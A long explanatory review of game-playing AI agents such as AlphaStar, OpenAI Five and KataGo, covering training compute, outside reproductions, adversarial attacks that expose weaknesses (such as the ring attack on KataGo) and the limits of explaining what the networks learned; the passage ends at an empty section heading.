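Models do worse when they play the game themselves than when they write a bot to play it. In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, models gave orders directly over 171 matches, and none got beyond beginner level. The best one won all 18 of its games, at $10.54 per game, but took only about 13 actions per minute, while AlphaStar makes about 160 decisions per minute. Older models sometimes treated the game as if players took turns, and lost their bases while still working out a move. Writing a bot avoids this problem because the model does its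 slow reasoning before the match starts.

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the League of Legends champions T1 in 2026. League of Legends is a five-a-side game much like Dota 2, so this would have been a far harder test than StarSkirmish. There appears to be no public record that the match took place by early December 2026.

An hour of a language model's time is cheap, but training the largest models takes far more computing power than training AlphaStar did. Bots written by language models therefore don't show that large computing budgets are unnecessary. The expense of training is easier to justify because the same model can also do many other jobs.

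Developers have also applied reinforcement learning to Brood War. *Pluto*, a bot with the same name as Astra's opponent, is a single network that learned by self-play and can play all three races. It runs on an ordinary gaming GPU, but as with AlphaStar, that doesn't show how much hardware its training required.

### Which savings carry over?

OpenAI showed two ways to reduce the computing power needed for Dota 2 itself. Rerun started with a settled design and used a fifth as much. Training more slowly with smaller batches might have cut that by another factor of about three, for a combined saving of about 15-fold. That estimate may be too high, and it leaves out the computing power used to find the design, but even a 15-fold saving would be small compared with the gap between Rerun and the Generals.io agent.

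A faster simulator would help less than the results in smaller games suggest. Running the games accounted for only about 30% of OpenAI Five's cost, and the rest went mostly to choosing moves and updating the network. The simulator would also be hard to build, and if it got some of Dota 2's many rules wrong, the agent could learn tricks that fail in the real game.

Methods that need fewer games could save much more, because they reduce every part of the computation. KataGo's extra predictions look like a good candidate. A Dota 2 agent could learn to predict which towers will fall or which heroes will die in the next few minutes, and neither task requires search. Nobody has published a full-scale test, and the gain might be smaller than in Go because OpenAI Five's detailed reward already gave it feedback on such events during the game.

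A value function that can see hidden information is already a proven way to save compute in StarCraft II. It made a large difference in DeepMind's tests of AlphaStar, and Winter also used one in CodeCraft. Choosing training samples by their advantage should be easy to try in Dota 2 or StarCraft II, but it mainly reduces the cost of updates. Updates made up about 30% of OpenAI Five's cost, so halving their cost would save about 15% of the total.

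Search is the hardest way to reduce computation to apply to games like StarCraft II. Ataraxos shows that search can work when pieces are hidden, but a Stratego program has time to simulate many futures before it moves. AlphaStar acts about every 370 milliseconds, and nobody has a StarCraft II simulator fast enough to play out many possible battles in that time. A learned model like DreamerV3's might replace the simulator if it could predict an opponent's hidden army and plans well enough.

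## Who can reproduce these agents?

Outsiders can't rerun the training of AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, because neither DeepMind nor OpenAI has released its full training code. Three Chinese companies have reimplemented AlphaStar's method and trained agents that play one StarCraft II race at roughly Grandmaster level. Nobody appears to have published a reproduction of OpenAI Five.

People use "reproduce" to mean three things. Rerunning means running the original code again to see whether it gives the same result. Rebuilding means writing new code from the published description, which tests whether the description contains everything that matters. Matching means reaching the same playing strength by any method, which shows that the level is attainable but gives little evidence about whether the original method works as described.

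### What DeepMind and OpenAI released

DeepMind published pseudocode for AlphaStar, replays of its games against people and a detailed description of its network. Blizzard and DeepMind had already released an interface that lets outside programs play StarCraft II.

In August 2022 DeepMind also opened a code repository called AlphaStar. It contains the network design and the code for learning from human replays, but no code for reinforcement learning through play. Its main page lists no trained parameters, and the repository, at 281 kilobytes, is too small to hold them. The 55 million parameters AlphaStar needs to play would fill about 110 megabytes even at two bytes each. The repository was last changed in September 2022, according to a copy of its record from April 2025.

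For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues published the training settings, the reward list, the observations and the history of surgeries. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released the training code or the parameters. The public could play against OpenAI Five for a few days in 2019, but the agent stayed on OpenAI's machines.

### How far DeepMind's code goes

Mathieu and colleagues built a benchmark, AlphaStar Unplugged, around the code DeepMind released. Agents may learn only from a fixed set of 1.4 million human games, more than 30 years of play, and can't play new games to collect more data. Researchers therefore don't need thousands of processors running StarCraft II, which makes the benchmark much cheaper to use than training a league.

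The best agents first learn to predict what human players do and how the games end. They then use the predicted results to improve on human play, either by making promising actions more likely during training or by searching ahead with a learned model during a match.

The value function has to stay fixed in the second step. When the team let it change along with the policy, the agent improved for a while and then got worse. This is probably because the new policy reaches situations the recordings don't cover, and the agent plays no new games that could correct wrong predictions there. Under these rules, PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, did no better than imitation, and agents based on DQN, the Atari program, never beat the built-in bot.

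Mathieu and colleagues also rated the 2019 AlphaStar agents on the same scale:

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| "Very hard" built-in bot | 1,000 |
| AlphaStar imitation, one network for all races (2019) | 1,171 |
| Unplugged imitation agent | 1,380 |
| AlphaStar imitation, one network per race, refined on expert games (2019) | 1,545 |
| Best Unplugged agent | 1,578 |
| Final AlphaStar (2019) | 2,968 |

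The released code reproduces and improves on AlphaStar's imitation stage, even though the Unplugged agents had the harder task of playing all three races with a single network. But most of AlphaStar's strength came from the stage whose code DeepMind did not release. The best Unplugged agent is still rated 1,390 points below the final AlphaStar, and on a standard Elo scale would win about one game in 3,000 against it.

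### Rebuilding the league

Three companies wrote that missing stage themselves. Tencent built TStarBot-X, and *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai. The Hong Kong-listed AI company SenseTime built DI-star and released it through its open-source platform (OpenDILab, *DI-star*, 2021).

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC | DI-star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
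| Races | all three | Zerg | Terran | Zerg |
| Maps in reinforcement learning | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7, later 3 |
| Chips | 384 TPU devices | 144 V100 GPUs | not stated | 128 A100 GPUs |
| Processor cores | 50,400 | 13,440 | not stated | about 10,000 |
| Training time | 44 days | 57 days | 58 days | about 2 months |
| Trained parameters released | no | yes | no | yes |

None of the three rebuilds reproduces the whole result. Training one race against itself avoids two-thirds of the work of building the final agents, and the agent doesn't have to learn how the other races fight. TStarBot-X and SCC also didn't have to move a virtual camera to see details and give some orders, as the final AlphaStar did.

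### Which of AlphaStar's settings failed at small scale

Han and colleagues began by copying AlphaStar's league as closely as they could, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Their whole system trained at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed and produced new data at 1/73 of its speed.

The copied league kept improving, but its play became less varied. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the league as a whole used few kinds of units.

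Much of the trouble came from returning exploiters to the imitation network. AlphaStar's league exploiters train for up to 2 billion steps at a time. With the eight GPUs that each exploiter had in Tencent's main run, 76.5 million steps took about 12 hours. AlphaStar's training period would therefore have taken

2 billion ÷ 76.5 million × 0.5 days ≈ 13 days

A 57-day run has room for only four such periods. Han and colleagues tried shorter ones, but then the reset exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, which kept getting stronger. They also started from a weaker imitation network than DeepMind's, which had reached Diamond. Theirs lost games to players in Platinum, one league lower.

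They made four changes to the league:

- **Exploiters continue from earlier exploiters.** A new one starts from a saved exploiter that beats the main agent in 20% to 50% of games. Such an exploiter is behind, but close enough to catch up. If there is none, the new exploiter starts from an imitation network.
- **Some exploiters specialize from the start.** Six of the eight exploiters in the main run began with imitation networks trained further on one human strategy or unit, such as attacking early with workers.
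- **Hand-written rules guide the main agent.** After it sees enemy aircraft, for instance, training pushes it towards the buildings that produce anti-air units. There are six such rules.
- **The main agent stays close to its recent self.** A penalty discourages it from moving far from its version of about 12 hours earlier in the first four minutes of a game. The imitation network stays the same throughout training, but this reference point improves with the agent.

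Han and colleagues compared the original league with these changes in week-long runs on all their hardware. The new exploiters made the main agents clearly stronger, the rules helped slightly, and the penalty brought the largest gain. The researchers added the changes in a fixed order, so it isn't clear how much the penalty would have helped alone.

The imitation stage also needed rebalanced training data, which the AlphaStar paper hardly discusses. StarCraft recordings contain huge numbers of routine actions and few of the rare but important ones. Han and colleagues showed the network fewer routine actions and up to ten times as many of the rare ones, which raised its win rate against the elite bot from 68% to 85%.

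TStarBot-X won all 24 games against two human Master players and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. The Grandmaster who won a game said TStarBot-X was bad at handling several fights at once. Wang and colleagues describe it as comparable to two Masters who don't specialize in Zerg, but this understates its strength, because both Grandmasters do play Zerg.

### Were the changes necessary?

Han and colleagues conclude that a faithful copy of AlphaStar can't succeed with so much less computing power, and that their changes are necessary. Their failed copies support the first claim fairly well, at least for Zerg. The second claim is too strong, because Wang and colleagues succeeded with a different set of changes and no hand-written rules.

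Each SCC agent learned from 1,000 simultaneous matches, compared with AlphaStar's 16,000, and played for about 30 years of game time. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 200 years played by the January 2019 version of AlphaStar. The final version played for about 1,100 years, so the reduction relative to that version was larger than they claimed.

They had also found that exploiters starting from the imitation network took longer and longer to train. Their solution, agent branching, copies the current main agent and trains the copy to follow one human strategy, z. The copy starts at a high level of play, so it can learn an attack such as the reaper rush, an early raid with fast infantry. Exploiters rewarded only for winning had rarely carried out this rush well. With branching, the main agent learned to defend against it.

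SCC won each of four five-game sets against players from Diamond to Grandmaster, losing three of the 20 games. In June 2020 it beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. Four games are too few to measure how much stronger it was, and neither player had much chance to look for weaknesses, but an agent far below professional level would be very unlikely to win all four.

DI-star's developers made a similar change. Late in training, they reset exploiters to an earlier version of the main agent, an idea they credit to TStarBot-X in *guidance to small scale training*. The SCC and TStarBot-X teams found the problem independently, so AlphaStar's resets probably depend on a large computing budget. Huang and colleagues later encountered it too.

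### DI-star and its public code

DI-star comes closest to an agent that outsiders can rerun. OpenDILab provides its training code, an imitation agent and several agents trained by reinforcement learning. Anyone with StarCraft II and a suitable GPU can play against them.

The evidence for DI-star's strength is weaker than for the other two. OpenDILab rates it as equal to Master or Grandmaster players, and SenseTime (2022) announced that DI-star had matched top professionals in multiple games. Neither gives a table of results against ranked opponents. The expert SenseTime quotes, eight-time Chinese champion Zhou Hang, works for the company.

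SenseTime also puts the training time at five weeks, while the project's guide gives two months. The guide's own numbers explain most of the difference:

2.2 million updates × 1.5 seconds ≈ 38 days

Five weeks is therefore about right for the time spent on updates. Interruptions may account for the rest of the two months, though the guide doesn't mention any.

Each of DI-star's four learners processed 192 sequences of 64 steps every 1.5 seconds, or about 8,200 steps per second. AlphaStar had twelve learners, each about six times as fast.

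### Rebuilding on one machine

The DI-star guide includes a version for a single PC with an 8-gigabyte GPU. This version learns from 9,000 replays. StarCraft II's built-in bots have ten levels, and the guide suggests testing this version against level 3. The full DI-star imitation agent beats the level-7 bot, called "elite", 97% of the time.

*mini AlphaStar* is a scaled-down rebuild intended for a single server, and it comes with trained agents. Its developers warn that training still takes a lot of computing power and is hardly possible on a laptop. An individual programmer, kimbring2, wrote another version with a smaller network and tested it on short exercises and one small map. kimbring2 is confident that a larger network would handle the larger game, but Tencent's experience suggests that a larger network alone would not be enough.

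Researchers with small budgets can also try to match some of AlphaStar's abilities without copying its design. In *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, Liu, Pang and colleagues extract common sequences of actions from expert games and let the agent choose whole sequences, which reduces the number of choices by a factor of ten. They also split the network into levels, so that one part makes broad decisions and others handle the details. An agent that chooses from a list of sequences is less flexible, because it can't easily produce one that no expert used.

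### Why is there no rebuilt OpenAI Five?

No one outside OpenAI appears to have published an agent that plays full five-against-five Dota 2 at anything like professional level. The Dota 2 section of the 2025 review by Li and colleagues covers only OpenAI Five. Hobbyists have written scripted bots for the game, but these bots don't test OpenAI's method.

These agents are hard to reproduce partly because training them takes so much computing power. Han and colleagues put OpenAI Five's hardware at 1,536 GPUs and 172,800 processor cores, more than ten times what they had for TStarBot-X. Even Rerun, which began with a finished design, played about 7,400 years of Dota 2.

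The StarCraft teams could also start from human games. DI-star's imitation agent won 87% of its games against the elite bot after two days of training on 56 GPUs, so its developers had a decent player before reinforcement learning began. OpenAI published no comparable starting point for Dota 2. A team that followed its method would begin with random play and might train for months before discovering that a setting was wrong.

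Access to the game probably also matters. Every StarCraft II rebuild used an interface and replay collection that Blizzard had prepared for researchers. Valve lets people write bots for Dota 2 but offers no similar package for large-scale training. Tencent, by contrast, has published strong agents for its own game, Honor of Kings, which is five-a-side and much like Dota 2.

### Why Go was easier

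DeepMind didn't release AlphaGo Zero's code either, but others soon rebuilt its method. Facebook released both the code and the trained network of ELF OpenGo, its copy of AlphaZero. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017 without a large company's backing. According to the project's README, repeating AlphaGo Zero's training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, so Pascutto asked volunteers to share the work. Their computers played games and sent the records to a central server, which trained the network.

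Go suits this arrangement because its rules are easy to program and don't change from month to month. A complete game is a short list of moves, so volunteers can easily upload it. AlphaGo Zero also trained on its latest 500,000 games, so a game remained useful for some time after a computer had played it.

OpenAI Five's training needed much fresher data, and volunteers' home computers, which can join and leave at any time, would often send their games too late. Volunteers might be able to help with a training method that tolerates old data better, but using one would mean designing a new system instead of reproducing OpenAI Five.

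### What was the main barrier?

For StarCraft II, computing power seems to have been a bigger obstacle than missing code. Three companies built agents without DeepMind's code. DI-star has since provided an alternative that anyone can download, but its suggested test on a single PC is still a match against a low-level bot. If missing code were the main obstacle, DI-star's release should have made much more difference.

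Teams did waste effort because details were missing. Wang and colleagues designed much of their system before DeepMind published the full method, and Han and colleagues had to work out for themselves how to balance the recordings. Solving these problems took skilled engineers, who are also easier for a company to hire. But the solutions are now public, so the next team won't have to repeat all of that work.

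A lack of human data doesn't explain why these agents are hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues trained imitation agents on 4,638 replays and on 105,034, and win rates against the elite bot peaked slightly above 70% in both cases. The larger collection helped only when they also used larger batches. Mathieu and colleagues found that training on a tenth of their games worked almost as well as training on all of them.

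Cheaper hardware and better methods have lowered the price. At one or two dollars per GPU-hour, renting DI-star's 128 GPUs for two months would cost between $180,000 and $370,000, excluding the 10,000 processor cores and failed attempts. That is far below the $3.2 million estimate for renting AlphaStar's chips, but DI-star also learned much less, since it plays only one race.

Even a perfect rebuild of AlphaStar could not repeat its original test. Han and colleagues note that an agent needs Blizzard's permission to play ranked matches on Battle.net, so their team and Wang's had to invite opponents instead. The game has also changed. OpenDILab trained DI-star on versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.3 and found that patch 5.0.9, from March 2022, greatly affected its performance. OpenDILab therefore tests the agent on version 4.10.0, which people can still install.

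Researchers can repeat matches between programs by using an old version of the game, but they can't reassemble the 2019 players against whom AlphaStar earned its ranking, and today's players would be out of practice with the old rules. The same problem affects OpenAI Five's match against OG, which used a version of Dota 2 that professionals no longer play.

### Companies, universities and reuse

The strongest StarCraft rebuilds all came from companies, which fits a wider pattern. *The De-democratization of AI* (Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large companies and elite universities had gained ground in AI research since deep learning took off in 2012, while other universities had lost it. The paper attributes this largely to unequal access to computing power. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu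 and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that academic-only teams had become less common in research that needs the most computing power, and that academics were turning to trained models that companies had released.

That second finding also suggests a way to narrow the gap. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* argues for building on already trained agents instead of starting from scratch each time. A university group could start with DI-star's Grandmaster-level agent and study a new training method for a few days, without repeating the two months of training that came before.

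Reusing a trained agent would not test whether the original training works, because the new agent starts with what the old one learned. It is also possible only if someone has released one. StarCraft II researchers can choose between Tencent's and SenseTime's agents, which both play only Zerg. Dota 2 researchers have no comparable agent to start from.

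## Can outsiders test them for weaknesses?

Outsiders have played a limited number of games against OpenAI Five and AlphaStar and can watch recordings, but they can't train an opponent against either finished agent. This is a serious limitation because ordinary games are a poor way to find an agent's worst weaknesses. The Go program KataGo was far stronger than any human and had been in public use for three years when researchers trained an opponent that beat it almost every time, even though amateurs can beat that opponent.

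### Strength and exploitability

A player can do well against the opponents it usually meets and still lose every game to someone who has studied it. Suppose the average opponent at a rock-paper-scissors tournament plays scissors 60% of the time, and rock and paper 20% each. A program that always plays rock wins 60% of its games, loses 20% and will probably finish near the top. An opponent who notices this will play paper and win every time. A program that chooses at random, with equal probabilities, finishes in the middle, but opponents can't gain an advantage by studying it.

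Exploitability measures this vulnerability. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then in a symmetrical game like this one

exploitability of an agent = the best average score any opponent can achieve against it

The program that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, and the random one has an exploitability of 0.

Nobody can check every possible opponent in a game as large as Go or StarCraft II, so researchers freeze the agent and train an adversary to beat it, much as exploiters do in AlphaStar's league. The adversary's score is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the adversary wins, the agent has a weakness, but a loss doesn't rule one out, because the adversary's training may have been too short or gone wrong.

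### What the public games showed

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five online in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. Berner and colleagues explain that they wanted to see whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently, which a single match against OG couldn't show. In total, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them.

That figure counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins. People often quit when they were losing, or even straight after the choice of heroes, though a few probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the win rate is

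(7,215 − 3,140) ÷ (7,257 − 3,140) ≈ 99.0%

so they make little difference.

OpenAI Five lost 42 games to only 29 teams, so 13 of the losses were to teams that had already beaten it. If every team had the same chance of winning each game, about 1 in 173, those 29 teams would have needed roughly 2,250 further games to win 13 more. Each team would have had to play about 77 more games in a four-day event, which is 58 hours of play at 45 minutes a game. It is much more likely that some teams were unusually good or had found an approach that worked repeatedly, but the totals don't show which.

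Human opponents noticed that earlier versions of OpenAI Five tended to join large group fights rather than gather resources. If the other team avoided fighting early on, OpenAI Five fell far behind, had no way to recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. The final version gathered resources when it was behind.

DeepMind designed AlphaStar's test so that opponents couldn't study the agents. They played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part, and Battle.net chose the opponents. For each race, DeepMind tested the agent over 30 games after imitation, 60 after 27 days of league training and 30 after the full 44 days. AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games of the 60-game test, so DeepMind ended that test while the rating was still rising. It spread the final games over several accounts to make the agent harder to recognize.

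Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this design doesn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if opponents played it repeatedly. Someone who meets an unfamiliar account once has little chance to learn its habits and no reason to prepare a strategy specifically for AlphaStar.

The test doesn't measure strength very precisely either. DeepMind calculated the final ratings from Blizzard's formula,

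chance of winning ≈ Φ((agent's rating − opponent's rating) ÷ 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a lead of 100 points into 57%. Under this formula, 30 games against evenly matched opponents leave a standard error of about 130 points. AlphaStar's Protoss rating was 61 points below Dario Wünsch's, so the games can't show which of them was stronger.

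DeepMind tested AlphaStar internally against 17 agents that follow human strategies. Because those agents never learned from AlphaStar's particular mistakes, the tests measured how well it coped with a range of strategies, not how exploitable it was. One of the 17 strategies was the cannon rush, which people still used to beat AlphaStar.

### Were the matches fair?

Superhuman speed or vision can hide an agent's weaknesses. An agent that controls several battles perfectly at once may win despite poor planning. Vinyals and colleagues note that earlier StarCraft bots issued tens of thousands of actions per minute or viewed the whole map at once, which made certain strategies useless against them.

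The version of AlphaStar that DeepMind presented in January 2019 had milder advantages of the same kind. It didn't have to move a camera to see details in different places, and its limits on how often it could act were looser than the final version's. In December 2018 it had beaten two professionals, Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Those matches used one map and one race, which wasn't the race Wünsch plays professionally.

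An early prototype with a camera then lost a game to Komincz. The loss doesn't show how much the wider view had helped, because the prototype was a different agent and Komincz had already played AlphaStar five times. DeepMind later made a more useful comparison, in which imitation agents beat the elite bot in 96% of games without the camera restriction and 87% with it.

DeepMind consulted professional players and Blizzard staff on limits to what the final version of AlphaStar could see and how fast it could act. If an enemy unit is visible but outside the camera, AlphaStar receives little more than the unit's owner and position. It can perform at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It takes about 110 milliseconds to process what it sees, in addition to the time it chooses to wait between observations.

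In the Battle.net games, AlphaStar performed fewer actions per minute than its human opponents:

| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, maximum | Humans, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 755 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 621 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 1,192 | 4,199 |

These counts don't fully settle the question, because a computer can make every action different and precise. The limit also allows short bursts. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so an agent that acted on every step could use all 22 actions in about one second, a rate of over 1,300 per minute, at the moment in a battle when speed matters most.

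Speed alone doesn't explain AlphaStar's success. In DeepMind's short training experiments, agents with looser limits on their actions ended up weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent their training refining how they controlled units in battle instead of learning a wider range of strategies. Much stricter limits also weakened the agents.

Wünsch wrote that the final AlphaStar had excellent control but didn't feel superhuman, and that it sometimes missed things when he multitasked. He had also played the January version, so he could compare the two, but he is an author of the paper. AlphaStar kept some advantages, such as selecting units anywhere on the map, but Vinyals and colleagues say it didn't seem to exploit them.

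OpenAI Five sees everything visible to its team at once and reacts in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than a typical person. Berner and colleagues treat reaction time as the main measure of dexterity in Dota 2, and the number of actions as the main measure in StarCraft. OpenAI Five also doesn't slow down when a lot is happening, so attacking in several places at once is probably less effective against it than against a human team.

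### How researchers beat KataGo

KataGo's trained networks are public, including earlier versions, so anyone can play unlimited games against them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used this access to train adversaries. An adversary has a network and a tree search much like KataGo's, but it trains differently:

- It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
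- When its search looks ahead, it predicts KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network.
- It starts against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to stronger versions and then to deeper search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this rule. It left stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as if they didn't matter. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, an area containing those stones didn't count as KataGo's. The adversary trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and won 99.9% of their games when KataGo played without search.

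This trick depends on a scoring rule, so it is weak evidence about KataGo's skill at Go. The researchers blocked it by preventing KataGo from passing too early. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games.

A second adversary, trained against the corrected program, found a real flaw in KataGo's play. In Go, a group of stones is captured when no empty points remain next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

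The second adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, a setting at which one move can take over an hour on a good home computer.

Yet the adversary plays Go badly. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs, forming another circle like those in AlphaStar's league. People can also copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose.

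Go players had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang, Gleave and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before. OpenAI Five's record in the Arena is therefore much less reassuring, because four days of public play could also miss a weakness this severe.

### Why the defences failed

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions from the ring attack as starting points for 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when the researchers trained it further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of its games with a slightly different ring.

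In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence at later stages and tried two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer.

The table shows the best-known attacks. The "Search" column gives the number of positions KataGo examined per move, and the last column compares the adversary's total training compute with that of the KataGo version it attacked.

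| KataGo version | Search | Games the adversary won | Adversary's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023, 5 months of ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, 1 year | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024, 1.4 years | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024, 1.4 years | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
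| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that the original attack used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, while Tseng and colleagues estimate 10%. Both papers count about 2,200 GPU-days for the adversary, so the difference comes from their estimates of KataGo's training. An attacker could always win half its games by repeating the victim's whole training to produce an equal copy, but most of these attacks used far less compute than that would take.

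The 467% in the last row is unusually high because the transformer network had trained for only 563 GPU-days and most of the adversary's total came from the original attack on KataGo. Adapting the adversary to the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, less than the network's own training.

The transformer experiment tested a suggestion by KataGo's developer that convolutional layers learn to judge a group's safety from local patterns and so misjudge very large groups. The transformer had the same weakness, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that only plays opponents like itself may never encounter the positions that reveal the mistake. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers. According to Tseng and colleagues, the mixed network handled a set of known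 ring positions better but was still vulnerable.

After nine rounds of attack and defence, the final version of KataGo beat every earlier adversary. Finding the attacks had taken 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. But a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Training this adversary took 5% as much computing power as training the defended version. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, the adversary won only 4%, so the defence made attacks harder. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The June 2022 version won 66% of games against the defended one when both examined 4,096 positions per move.

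Another adversary exploited a different flaw in the December 2023 version. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones, apparently to set up a recapture that was illegal under a rule against repeating earlier board positions. That adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

Almost any amateur can avoid these mistakes. To defeat the ring attack, a player only needs to capture the small group inside the ring first. Tseng and colleagues show that, as of May 2024, KataGo had not learned this general lesson from training on known attacks. It may be able to learn it from many more attacks, and newer versions may have improved.

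### Why Shin Jin-seo's win is different

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. Shin began each game with a two-stone handicap, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Both margins are smaller than the head start, so KataGo played better than Shin from the opening position in both games. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin planned to avoid fights and protect territory. The ring attack instead requires a complicated fight around a large group.

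The result was still impressive, since KataGo had won most of its earlier two-stone games against professionals. It shows that a great player can sometimes hold on to a lead against KataGo. Pelrine's wins are much stronger evidence of a flaw, because he gave KataGo a large lead and still won.

### Do agents for other games have such weaknesses?

Recent experiments in other games suggest that KataGo's vulnerability isn't peculiar to Go, which has no hidden information and few legal moves compared with StarCraft II. *VGC-Bench* (2025) tested agents for competitive Pokémon battles, where players don't know everything about the other team. In each of four settings, an adversary trained against the highest-rated agent was winning nearly every game after three million steps.

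The best Pokémon agent also played people, winning all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But strong players adapted and beat it after enough games in a row. AlphaStar was tested anonymously on Battle.net to prevent this kind of learning.

Ordinary results can also hide large differences between agents. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), two agents for a digital card game were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against trained adversaries. Each attack was run only once, so luck may explain part of the gap.

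Wang, Gleave and colleagues suggest that leagues like AlphaStar's may make agents harder to exploit than self-play does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some support from a fighting game, where league training helped make agents more robust. But people could still beat them quite consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using low kicks at the right time.

### What each kind of access allows

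| Access | What outsiders can do | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | measure speed, look for habits and study defeats | yes | yes | yes |
| Games | try a strategy and repeat it if it works | four days in 2019 | limited, anonymous games in 2019 | unlimited |
| Unlimited queries | train an adversary against a frozen copy | no | no | yes |
| Parameters | also examine the network's calculations and train defences | no | no | yes |

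Recordings of games can reveal bad habits, such as AlphaStar's poor scouting, but they can't show what the agent would have done if its opponent had played differently.

People can test their ideas by playing games, but training an adversary takes far more games than a public event can provide. The original ring adversary learned from roughly 136 million new positions, assuming the data rate Tseng and colleagues give. If each game supplied 200 new positions, training took about 700,000 games, nearly 100 times as many as were played in the whole Arena.

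The attacks on KataGo worked with unlimited queries to the network, on any positions the adversaries chose, and without its parameters. A company could therefore let outsiders run a similar test on the company's machines without releasing the agent. If it released the parameters, outsiders could also retrain the agent and check whether a defence works, as Tseng and colleagues did.

Keeping an agent private doesn't fully protect it if similar agents are public. After researchers found the ring attack using KataGo, people used it successfully against other Go programs, including FineArt, which Tencent has never released. StarCraft researchers could try something similar with the public parameters of DI-star or TStarBot-X, which trained in leagues as AlphaStar did. Any weakness they found might also exist in AlphaStar, but they couldn't check.

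Even with full access, a thorough test of OpenAI Five would take a lot of computing power. Most of the successful attacks on KataGo used 5% to 14% of its training compute. The same share of OpenAI Five's optimization compute would be 39 to 108 petaflop/s-days, not counting the compute needed to run the games. The upper figure is about 70% of what Rerun used.

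## Can anyone explain what they learned?

Researchers can describe how OpenAI Five and AlphaStar play, and OpenAI has shown some of what OpenAI Five's memory contains. Nobody appears to have published an account of how either network computes its decisions. Researchers have come much closer to explaining a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but it has 1.29 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as OpenAI Five.

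### Three levels of explanation

Suppose an agent retreats from a fight. One explanation describes a pattern in its behaviour, such as usually retreating when outnumbered. Another identifies information the network holds, such as a number inside it that rises as more enemies approach. A third would trace the computation by showing how that number makes retreating more probable.

| Level | What it reveals | Access required |
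|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | what the agent does, and when | recordings or games |
| Information | what the network's activations contain | activations recorded over many games |
| Computation | how the network turns observations into actions | the parameters, or a way to change activations and rerun the network |

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs, including the state of an LSTM. They change at every timestep, while the parameters stay the same during a match. Outsiders have only recordings of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, so they can study only the systems' behaviour.

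### What the agents do

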